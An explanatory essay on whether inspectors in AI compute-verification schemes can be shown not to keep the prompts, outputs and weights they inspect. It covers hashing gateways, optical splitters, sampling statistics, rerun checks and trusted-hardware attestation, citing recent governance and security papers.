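# Can AI compute monitoring be verified not to retain the data it inspects?

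## What a no-retention claim has to cover

In compute monitoring, an outside party checks what the processors in an AI data centre are computing. It exists mainly in proposals written for treaties and regulations that would limit how states or companies build and use AI. Most would require someone to examine another party's data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, of everything that passes, and the hashes go to an inspector. The inspector later picks some of them and demands the data behind them. If the data centre serves a language model to paying customers, that data is the original prompts and answers. The company running the data centre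 sends it to a separate, closed facility, where software reruns the work and tests it against the rules, and the inspector learns the result. If one of the samples held a customer's unreleased source code, the company would need a way to know that nobody had kept it.

Cankaya and colleagues require that the inspector be unable to extract the company's proprietary information from the device on the cables. They leave the closed facility, where the readable data goes, outside the scope of their paper.

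### Why anyone would monitor a data centre

A state that limits its own AI projects gives something up for very little if a rival secretly continues. States may therefore refuse any limits unless they can check on each other, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that governments took decades to agree to it because they first had to solve the problem of verification.

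States might want to check compliance with many kinds of rules. Baker and colleagues list tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt to work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, disclosure of the computing used in training, and restrictions on models specialised for military purposes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training runs. Enforcing that cap would leave little margin for error. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, in which 1% of the capacity goes unaccounted for. Those 100 chips would reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.

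Power measurements taken from outside the building may not be enough to catch this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from such measurements when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer. Harack and colleagues prefer tests on the actual data because power or heat measurements would support only broad guesses about what the chips did.

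The politics are at an early stage. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodo's blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that arrangements both countries could accept still need research and testing. A domestic regulator or an exporting country could use many of the same verification methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use advanced chips might replace some blanket export bans.

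### Whose data, and what kind

The operator runs the data centre and has to show that it complies, and the inspector checks that it does. The verification literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier, and under a treaty a state could be both at once. The data owner is anyone whose prompts, outputs, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are inspected. The data owner is easily overlooked because the operator does the negotiating. One exchange with a chatbot may contain a customer's secret, the confidential instructions of the firm that built the chatbot, and the output of a third company's model.

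Harack and colleagues concentrate on state secrets, reasoning that a method good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could probably protect companies and individuals as well. That seems right about the strength of the protection but less right about bargaining power, because an army can refuse an inspection, while nobody asks a chatbot's customers for their consent.

Baker and colleagues divide what an inspector may need to examine into models, data and code, where data includes training material and the prompts and outputs of a deployed model. A no-retention claim also has to cover usage records, which show which chips ran what, when and for how long. These records can be sensitive because, as Gloria Z points out, the timing and volume of traffic can be enough to identify users.

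A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a slow enough cable makes it impractical to copy out. But a prompt containing a trade secret may take up only a few kilobytes, and no realistic limit on the cable's speed will stop that from getting out.

Fear about what information inspectors might take with them has undermined inspections before. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he was concerned they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning an attack.

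### Why a copy is hard to rule out

Non-retention means that no usable copy of the inspected data exists outside its owner's control once the inspection ends. One can sometimes prove this for physical objects. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) gives the example of a locked safe. If someone who has never had the key returns the safe, that proves they have given up any chance of reading what is inside. Returning a digital file does not prove this, because the holder may have kept a copy that is as good as the original.

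Copying data leaves no mark on the original, so a server cannot prove that it kept no backup, as *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) restates this impossibility for all classical information. The argument does not extend to quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. If an inspector melted a disk in front of witnesses, they would know that the disk was gone but not whether another disk held a copy of its data.

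Harack and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry throughout verification, where it is often simple to show that something exists but much harder to show that it does not. They have a partial workaround for chips, whose supply is finite. The more chips an operator accounts for, the fewer remain for hidden work. Copies of a file have no such limit, since making a thousand of them takes almost no effort. Harack and colleagues concede that it is "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied data. Their own scheme for confidential inspection nevertheless depends heavily on a final step in which the sensitive data "is verifiably deleted" from a neutral facility.

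In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe the copy problem, in which anyone who receives information also gains technical control over its further use, though law and reputation may still restrain them. They think this problem "can never truly be solved", but are much more hopeful about methods that let one party compute on data without ever receiving it in readable form. If they are right, avoiding a readable copy is a better strategy than trying to prove afterwards that it is gone, which may be impossible.

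### The basic tools

Four cryptographic tools come up in nearly every proposal. A hash, described above, is always the same for the same data, and nobody can practically recover the data from it or find different data with the same hash. A commitment uses a hash to bind a party to data it has not yet shown. The operator takes a message *m*, picks a secret random number *r*, and publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. If it later reveals *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* and check that *m* is the message it committed to. Without the random number, an inspector could identify a guessable message by hashing every likely one and seeing which matched.

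Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt data with the public key that a machine has published, but only the private key held inside that machine can decrypt it. The private key can also sign a document, and anyone with the public key can then check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

None of the four detects copying. A hash matches a stolen copy as well as it matches the original, and a signed certificate of deletion proves only who signed it. Encryption can make a copy useless to people without the key, which is why the definition of non-retention refers to *usable* copies. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre whose outputs need both the operator's key and the inspector's key to open, so that neither side could read a copy alone. This protection may not last. *Proving Erasure* notes that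 an adversary can store an encrypted message until its encryption becomes obsolete.

Larger constructions build on these tools. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to hide code and data from the machine's owner, and to give a remote party a signed report of which program it loaded. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is meant to let several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that generating such proofs for AI still takes a lot of computation.

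### Four claims that sound alike

"We keep nothing" can mean at least four things, and people run them together all the time.

A no-retention claim can mean that the inspector cannot read the data. This is valuable because a party that never had readable data cannot keep it, but it covers only the party named in the claim. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant program in a TEE in Amazon's cloud and confirms that the program is running unaltered. The program then sends the user's prompts to Anthropic's model, as it was designed to do. Amazon cannot read the data, but Anthropic receives it without any bug or break-in.

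A no-retention claim can mean that the inspection program does not store the data. A hardware report can show which program is running, but somebody still has to work out what that program does. Gloria Z observes that a user who did not write the code must determine whether the hardware is guaranteeing privacy or guaranteeing the retention of everything. A program that stores nothing itself can also send all the data to another server that stores it.

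A no-retention claim can also mean that a particular memory was wiped. Even excellent evidence of this covers only one device at one time, so it cannot rule out a backup that somebody made an hour earlier.

The data owner wants assurance that no copy exists anywhere. Nobody can prove this directly for ordinary data that somebody else has been able to read. Of the other claims, only unreadability comes close to implying it, and only in a much stronger form. If nobody except the owner could *ever* read the data, then no usable copy can exist. Otherwise, one has to rule out each place where a copy could arise and each party that could make it.

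The word "leak" is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues use it for any unauthorised access, public or not, and treat narrow access for checking compliance as authorised. By that definition, an inspector who reads a sample during an agreed check has not leaked it. It becomes a leak if the inspector keeps the sample and later reads it for another purpose, even without sharing it with anyone.

### Where a copy can arise, and who could make it

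| Place | How a copy could arise | Who is well placed to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data enters the inspecting device | A second tap on the cable; the archive from which the operator answers challenges | The operator's staff, or an intruder in its network |
| Inside the device | Logs, temporary files, memory that other software manages to read | The party running the machine, the hardware maker, an intruder |
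| In what the device sends out | Data hidden in a verdict, a log entry or the timing of messages | The inspector, if it wrote the checking program |
| In what remains afterwards | Disks, backups, stored keys, faulty parts that leave for repair | The party running the machine, or whoever takes the hardware away |

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator must keep an archive of everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires, because otherwise it could not answer a challenge. The scheme therefore requires a copy of the data, although it is supposed to leave none. If a customer's contract promised prompt deletion, the operator breaks that promise before any inspector looks at the data.

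Outgoing messages are a problem because data can be hidden in very little space. Harack and colleagues worry that an operator could smuggle data out in the last digits of timestamps, where an observer would expect noise. An inspector's program could similarly hide data in its verdicts. Cankaya and colleagues try to guard against smuggling by either side. Their design re-times the hashes on their way to the inspector and lets the operator observe every bit the inspector receives.

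A neutral body that both sides trust, rather than the inspector, might run the inspecting machine. But that body would be one more party, and a very well-informed one, that could misuse what it sees. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. An intruder could also steal the data even if all of these parties were honest. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be robust against serious attack by a state with competent hackers. A facility that collected samples from many operators would presumably be a priority target for such a state.

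### Three adversaries

Much of the writing on verification assumes that the operator is the party likely to cheat, by hiding forbidden work. When the concern is data retention, the inspector and the equipment supplier are also suspects, and the amount of evidence needed depends on how capable and determined they are.

The mildest case is a careless company that intends to delete the data but leaves a debugging log switched on. Gloria Z describes how routine friction weakens security: updates go uninstalled, software keeps accepting revoked keys, and signature checks don't verify anything. Competent outside reviewers should find many of these problems, because nobody is hiding them.

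A no-retention claim has to cover a dishonest company that wants the data, owns the machine that processes it, and has physical access to that machine. Gloria Z notes that trusted hardware was originally designed to stop attacks through software, while protection against physical attacks normally relies on cameras and locked cages. These do little good when the attacker controls them. Harack and colleagues borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that follows the rules only where breaking them might get it caught. This model is hard to apply to retention, because copying data leaves no evidence.

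The hardest case is a state with influence over chip makers, because it may have had access to the hardware before anyone inspected it and can pressure the firm that made it. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, can in principle forge a valid report for any program without possessing the chip. Examining the chip would not help much, since Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand well-resourced states. Gloria Z, writing in June 2026, still considers hardware auditability the biggest problem, but thinks open chip designs and years of hostile testing could reduce it. Gloria Z adds that, in the meantime, parties to a treaty would probably not accept relying only on chip makers all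 headquartered in one country.

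## Giving the inspector fingerprints and samples instead of the data

An inspector cannot keep data that it never received, so an assessor should begin with how little the inspector could manage with.

Power meters would give the inspector almost nothing to keep, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the undeclared work the meters could miss. Baker and colleagues sketch a far more intrusive option, in which network taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the AI chips. The taps would have to sample, because one carrying 100 gigabytes a second would otherwise fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. But each sample is a copy of somebody's data. Cankaya and colleagues try to get most of the evidence by sending the inspector hashes instead of copies.

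### What the gateway hashes

Customers' requests reach a data centre encrypted. A server near the entrance decrypts them, and the internal network carries the readable requests to the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues place the gateway just behind that server, so that everything entering or leaving the cluster passes through it. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the gateway hashes the encrypted traffic instead, and the operator stores the keys with its records so that the inspection facility can decrypt the records later. This variation on the main design seems better for data owners, because the gateway, which contains the inspector's electronics, then handles no readable text.

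The gateway cleans each packet of traffic before hashing it, because packets contain addressing fields whose values the sender can choose and could use to pass a message. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry as little information as possible. Neither side may control the random numbers, so each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

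The gateway then computes one hash over the contents of each group of packets, using a group size the two sides agreed in advance. The hashes travel to the inspector over an optical fibre that carries nothing else. They have no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide data, so each side keeps its own record of when each hash arrives.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

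The inspector relies on the processor that computes the hashes, so the operator has a chip it doesn't trust reading its traffic. The operator needs to know that this chip sends out only hashes.

A passive optical splitter lets the operator check what the inspector receives. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter runs no program, and Cankaya (2026) argues that a microscope is enough to inspect it, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a single-author working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The operator attaches its own receiver to one branch and sees the same bits as the inspector. It also has its own copy of the traffic, so it can recompute every hash and compare. An extra bit in the stream would cause a mismatch.

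The chip might still signal through the light, for example by varying its timing or wavelength. To prevent this, the operator puts a relay on the fibre. The relay converts the hashes into electrical signals, then retransmits them as new light at times the operator controls. The inspector has no reason to trust the relay, which could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the inspector's processor for checking.

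This is why Cankaya and colleagues say that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The inspector relies on the hash processor, the operator relies on the relay, and the only parts both must trust are pieces of glass. This avoids the very hard problem of verifying how a chip was manufactured. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance of this against a highly capable adversary.

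The splitter lets the operator check what crosses the cable but not what stays in the gateway's memory, so it can't show that the gateway retains nothing. The gateway must hold packets briefly to re-time them, and a malicious processor might keep some of that data. It could not send the data down the fibre unnoticed, but somebody might carry it out of the building. Cankaya lists three routes open to a malicious inspector: the watched fibre, a stray signal that escapes the site, and compromised inspectors or guards. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch each other. An operator would presumably also insist that no gateway hardware leave the site intact.

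Nobody has yet shown that the complete device works. Cankaya and colleagues report a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that each part already exists at the necessary speed. Stock exchanges, for instance, use similar hardware to tap and timestamp trading networks. They also want specialists in cyber and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

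### What the design takes for granted

The largest assumption is that the gateway is the only way for data to get in or out. That requires guarding the building against hidden cables and radio transmitters, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They consider a cluster that serves a language model to outside customers, with at least roughly as much data leaving as entering, and they put no limit on what a sender might hide in an incoming prompt. They do not try to find secret data centres or decide which computations a treaty should forbid.

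For data owners, the most important omission is the closed facility that examines the readable samples, because a copy is most likely to be made there. The splitters therefore support a strong claim about the hashes but none about the samples. The claim that the inspector "only receives hashes" is true of the gateway but leaves out this facility.

Both the splitters and the sampling matter, though, because they decide how much reaches that facility.

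### Who keeps the records

The operator stores the readable records, and both sides store the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. They assume the most wasteful case, in which every token travels in its own 200-byte packet with its own hash. In a year, the operator would accumulate about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the inspector about 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's archive would fill 45,000 hard drives and cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would cut the inspector's share to about 2 petabytes.

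The operator also keeps an index for answering challenges. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens, one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector challenges that hash, the operator looks it up in the index and sends both prompts and both answers to the inspection facility. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the inspector's value. This single challenge discloses two conversations to the facility, and they may belong to different customers.

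Dividing the storage this way largely answers one objection to non-retention. If an inspector has deleted its evidence, nobody can check its accusation that a state broke a treaty, or discover that it carelessly cleared a state that cheated. With the gateway, the inspector can delete its sample and keep the hash. A later reviewer can ask the operator for the same record, confirm that it matches the hash and repeat the test. The operator might destroy an embarrassing record, but then it couldn't answer a challenge, and Cankaya treats a missing record as an outright failure.

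This makes the inspector accountable for its verdicts but not for any copies it makes, which a hash cannot detect. It also leaves some disputes open, because a failed match could come from cheating or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed matches.

The drawback for data owners is that the operator has to keep their prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this storage. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them when asked. Small customers could declare that they comply, with identity checks on a few to confirm that they are small. The operator could delete records after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or store them in the customer's own country.

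They also suggest blind sampling. The inspector picks hashes without knowing what is behind them, and the operator then stores only the matching records and can delete the rest. This seems the best fit with a promise of non-retention, because only a small sample is kept. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator that learns the selection while work is still under way might change its behaviour. Deleting the other records would also prevent anyone from rechecking them later with better software. Cankaya values such rechecks because a cheat has to fool future programs as well as present ones.

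### How many records a challenge opens

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the operator's records are false and that the inspector opens *k* of them at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* picks miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues consider a case where one record in 1,000 is false (*p* = 0.001) and the inspector checks 3,200 records (*k* = 3,200). The chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one. This chance does not depend on the size of the data centre. They assume that a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,200 samples from one day would be about one request in 5 million.

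The number of records to open depends very heavily on how small a violation the inspector wants to catch:

| Share of records that are false | Records to open for a 95% chance of finding one | Records to open for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each time the tolerated share falls by a factor of ten, the inspector has to open about ten times as many records. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more. So an inspector can check compliance with a treaty that limits large-scale training while leaving nearly all customer data unopened, but can't do the same for a rule against even one forbidden conversation. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports that an auditor who opens a tenth of a dataset has a more than 99%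 chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. To be 95% sure of finding that one item, the auditor would have to open 95% of the data.

Penalties can replace some disclosure. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if cheating brings a gain *G* and getting caught brings a penalty *R*, a party that cares only about the average outcome does at least as well by being honest when its chance of getting caught is at least *G*/(*G* + *R*). If that chance is 10%, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, while at 96% about a twenty-fourth of the gain is enough. A treaty with severe and credible penalties could therefore require states to open fewer records, though states may doubt that anyone would impose such penalties on a great power.

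The formula also depends on three unstated conditions: the facility can recognise a false record, the sample is chosen at random, and the pool is complete. Sampling cannot show that nothing was left out of the pool, but the gateway helps by hashing everything that passes through it.

Selecting samples at random protects data owners as well as the inspector. In the gateway design, the inspector chooses which hashes to challenge. An inspector that wanted a particular company's secrets could challenge hashes from the hours when that company was busy and claim to be sampling. Karamuk and colleagues address the opposite problem, a data holder that shows only flattering samples, but their remedy would work against both. The holder registers hashes of all its items with several independent servers. A public network that no single party controls releases a new random number every three seconds, and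 the number released two rounds after registration determines which items the holder must reveal. Anyone can recompute the selection afterwards. The selection is unbiased if any colluding members of the network are too few to control the random number and at least one of the required servers is honest about when it received the hashes. The holder must also be unable to start again under a new name when it dislikes the selection.

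Random selection gives the least protection to data that every check needs. A customer's prompt may have one chance in millions of being opened, but rerunning any answer requires the exact weights of the model that produced it, so the weights would enter the inspection facility with the first challenge.

### Limiting what the outputs could hide

If a rerun reproduces an answer exactly, the answer contains only what the declared computation would produce, but if the rerun only comes close, the difference could carry hidden results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a companion proposal on this idea. It isolates the operator's computers so that all their traffic passes through a device called an interlock, which records commitments to the traffic in encrypted form. The inspector then picks outputs at random and challenges the operator to show that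 a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. One standard measure of the unexplained information in a token is log₂(1/*q*) bits, where *q* is the probability the rerun gives that token. This is zero for a token predicted with certainty and one bit for a token predicted with probability one half.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing methods for checking reruns leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. Across 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would add up to about 40 megabits a second, enough in the worst case to send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. They consider this by far the largest of the remaining hidden channels.

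The slack comes mostly from rounding. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, which changes the last digits of the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can predict the exact outputs of several generations of Nvidia chips if the operator records the right details about how it ran the model. The check then becomes a pass or fail. That should help with retention too, because a facility can hide less data in a pass or fail than in a statistical score, and fewer ambiguous results mean fewer reasons to demand more records.

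Exactness can reduce privacy, however. Operators process many customers' prompts together in batches, and in some models the other prompts in a batch can change the answer. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the whole batch in such cases, which would bring unrelated customers' prompts into the facility. Cankaya thinks recording the batch's size may be enough, which would avoid this.

*Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three ways to rerun the work while keeping it confidential:

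- The operator reruns it inside an enclosure that the inspector controls.
- The inspector reruns it inside an enclosure that the operator controls.
- The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, and nobody else handles the data.

The choice matters a good deal for non-retention. An inspector that controls the enclosure may be able to decide what leaves it, including disks. If the operator controls the enclosure, the inspector's computers still read the data, but the operator can refuse to let them leave. Only the zero-knowledge proof removes the readable copy. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype.

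The inspector may also be able to ask a question that takes less content to answer. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that serving a model to customers naturally has a property, compartmentalization, that training a frontier model cannot have. An inspector that only needed to rule out frontier training could check for compartmentalization without requiring the developer to reveal confidential information.

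### What the fingerprints still reveal

Cankaya points out that when each hash covers an arbitrary slice of traffic, the inspector cannot tell whether the slice belongs to a chat or a file download. But if every hash covers the same number of packets, the inspector can work out how much traffic passed from the number of hashes, and roughly when from their arrival times. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge a similar leak in their own protocol, where a commitment discloses the number of items and any description attached to them. How much this matters probably depends on where the gateway sits. Counts for a whole data centre combine the traffic of thousands of customers, but Cankaya also considers taps around groups of a few hundred chips, and a single customer might rent a whole group.

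In Cankaya's system, the operator can also choose to publish labels that identify one range of hashes as an answer to a prompt and another as a file. Labels make challenges more useful because the inspector can ask for a complete object, but this also makes it easier to single out something interesting. Faults can leak information too, since a dishonest device could send one bit by failing on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

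Short messages are the easiest to recover from their hashes. If a packet contains a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, and the rest of the packet is predictable, an inspector can hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a message must be to resist this. They assume a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second for a month, or about 5.2 × 10²⁰ in total. It could try every possible sequence of up to 3.9 tokens. Real text is much easier to guess than random tokens, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the limit rises to about 7. They recommend at least 10 tokens per packet, or a hash that covers 100 packets. An unpredictable timestamp inside the packet would also prevent the inspector from guessing its contents.

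Length protects less against an inspector that already has a document and wants to know whether the operator has it too. Karamuk and colleagues guard against this by mixing a secret random number into each hash. With the gateway's plain hashes, the inspector could check for a match only by reproducing the packets exactly, which may be hard for a chat but easier for a standard file.

Larger groups of packets make guessing harder, but they also make each challenge more intrusive. Unless the gateway first sorts packets by connection, neighbouring packets in a busy data centre will often belong to different customers. A hash over 100 one-token packets could therefore cover 100 conversations, and 3,200 challenges could bring up to 320,000 conversations into the inspection facility.

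## How trusted hardware shows which inspection program is running

The inspection facility can't judge those conversations from their hashes, so a program has to read the conversations themselves, and a program that can read a record can also copy it. The operator and the inspector could both examine a program's code and agree to use it, but whoever runs the facility's computers might then load a different one. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor described earlier, is meant to prevent that substitution.

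### Keeping the machine's owner out

Data centres usually run programs inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. The software that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all of their memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor. The hypervisor can start, pause and stop a confidential virtual machine but can't read its memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

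*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD protects a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. A small security processor on the chip generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine. Circuits on the same chip encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The chip also checks memory accesses to catch a hypervisor that swaps in altered or outdated data. No software on the main processor can read the key. If the chip discards the key when a session ends, any data left in the memory chips can't be decrypted, which also helps prevent retention.

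The protection doesn't cover disks or networks, so the program itself has to encrypt anything it writes to a file or sends in a message. It also doesn't stop someone who can log in from reading the data. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator who uses Kubernetes, a common tool for managing programs in data centres, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there. Their system therefore checks the individual application as well as the virtual machine before it releases any keys, and it disables the functions that copy memory to a file.

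### How a chip identifies a program

As a confidential virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes its initial memory one small block, or page, at a time. It folds each page into a running hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ)

Here *c*ₙ is the hash of the page's contents, *a*ₙ is the address where the page will sit, and *s*ₙ is the page's type and access permissions. The last value is the program's measurement. Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement.

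On a typical AMD machine, the measurement covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system, a small set of start-up files and the start-up options. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or a network. A start-up program can make up for this by checking later files against a list that the measurement covers. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, does this with a configuration file.

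The chip must also prove that it is genuine. AMD fuses secrets into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a signing key from those secrets and its firmware versions. The key is different on every chip and changes with each firmware update. AMD issues a certificate for this key and signs it with an intermediate key, which AMD certifies with a closely guarded root key. Intel's TDX works similarly, except that a separate protected program on the same machine signs the report.

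### One inspection session

Suppose the inspector has challenged a hash, and the hashed record is a customer's prompt and the model's answer. The inspector runs the facility's computers. The operator has an encrypted copy of the record and wants only the agreed program to read it.

1. The inspector starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the agreed program. The chip measures it.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, inside its protected memory.
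3. The operator sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program hashes the random number together with its public key and asks the chip for a report. An AMD report has room for 64 bytes of the program's choosing, and the hash goes there. The chip signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long.
5. The operator checks the report.
6. If the report passes, the operator encrypts the record's decryption key with the program's public key and sends it along with the encrypted record.
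7. The program decrypts the record, confirms that it matches the hash from the gateway, runs its tests and sends out a verdict.
8. The inspector shuts the virtual machine down.

This exchange is called remote attestation, and most of its security depends on how carefully the operator carries out the fifth step. The operator traces the certificates back to AMD's root key, using its own stored copy of the root certificate because an impostor on the network could supply a fake one. It confirms that AMD hasn't revoked any of the certificates and that the report's signature is valid. It compares the measurement with the published one for the agreed program. It also has to reject firmware versions with known flaws and any machine that started with debugging switched on.

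The random number prevents the inspector from replaying a report from an earlier, honest session. The public key is at least as important, because without it the inspector could forward a genuine report alongside its own key, and the operator would then encrypt the record for the inspector.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a similar procedure for releasing the key to a model's weights. A separate server holds the key, checks the report and releases the key only to an approved program. The two companies recommend logging every release. They also warn that if this server belongs to a cloud provider, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could edit the rules and give themselves the key. In an inspection, the operator would presumably want to run the key server on its own premises.

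AMD chips can also check a program before it starts. The program's owner can sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip then refuses to start a program with any other measurement under that signature.

Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues ran 100 attestations of a TDX virtual machine together with an NVIDIA H200, and each took 1.16 seconds on average, with the checking software on the same computer. At that speed, a separate attestation for each of 3,200 records would take about an hour. Restarting the virtual machine between records would take longer, but it would stop one customer's data from staying in memory while the program reads another's.

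### What a valid report establishes

If the report passes every check, the operator knows that a genuine AMD chip, running firmware of a stated version, loaded this exact set of bytes, and that the program supplied this hash when it asked for the report. Asad and colleagues note that the code may still be faulty, may have been compromised since it started, or may be leaking data through a side channel, such as the timing of its operations. If the code is secret, the report identifies the program but offers no evidence that it does what its maker claims.

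A program that saves every record to a disk can therefore produce a perfectly valid report.

Trusting that the chip is genuine also means trusting AMD's factories, firmware and handling of keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. They also assume that whoever houses the machine won't physically attack the chip, which the parties to a treaty can't take for granted. Published attacks have tested both assumptions.

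The report doesn't give the chip's location, so the operator can't tell from it alone whether the machine is in the agreed facility. But AMD's reports can include a number unique to each chip. The two sides could record these numbers when they install the machines and reject reports from any other chip.

A report also covers only the virtual machine that produced it. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different program, and neither machine would have information about the other. This gap is fairly harmless for data retention, because the operator never sends the second program a key. It matters far more for a treaty that limits computing, because the second machine could be doing forbidden work.

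### Connecting a measurement to readable code

A measurement is a string of numbers that an outsider can't interpret until somebody connects it to code that people can read. Programmers write source code, and a tool called a compiler turns it into the binary, the file that the machine runs. The chip measures this binary, not the source code that an assessor reads.

The most convincing way to connect the measurement to the source code is a reproducible build. One party compiles the program and publishes the binary, and the others compile the same source themselves and check that they get an identical file. Asad and colleagues stress that the files must match byte for byte. A different timestamp inside the file, or a slightly newer version of a third-party component, changes the measurement even if the program behaves the same, so the parties have to fix the version of every tool and component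 in advance.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if one party controls how the program is built, the others can't be sure that it hasn't added a function to reveal their data. An intruder in the build system could also add one. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopting a program that a third party has built and checked. Both options are weaker than a reproducible build, because analysts can miss a well-hidden change and a third party is one more organisation to trust. Gloria Z mentions a common compromise in which an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, builds the program and signs a statement of which source it used.

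Even with a perfect build, an inspector could prepare a special version of the program for one target. A public log of released software can help prevent this. The publisher records every release and its measurement in a list that nobody can alter without being noticed, and the operator refuses to send a key to any program that isn't on it. A listed release may still be bad, but an inspector that wanted to keep one company's records would have to publish the program that did so, and other operators and data owners could examine it.

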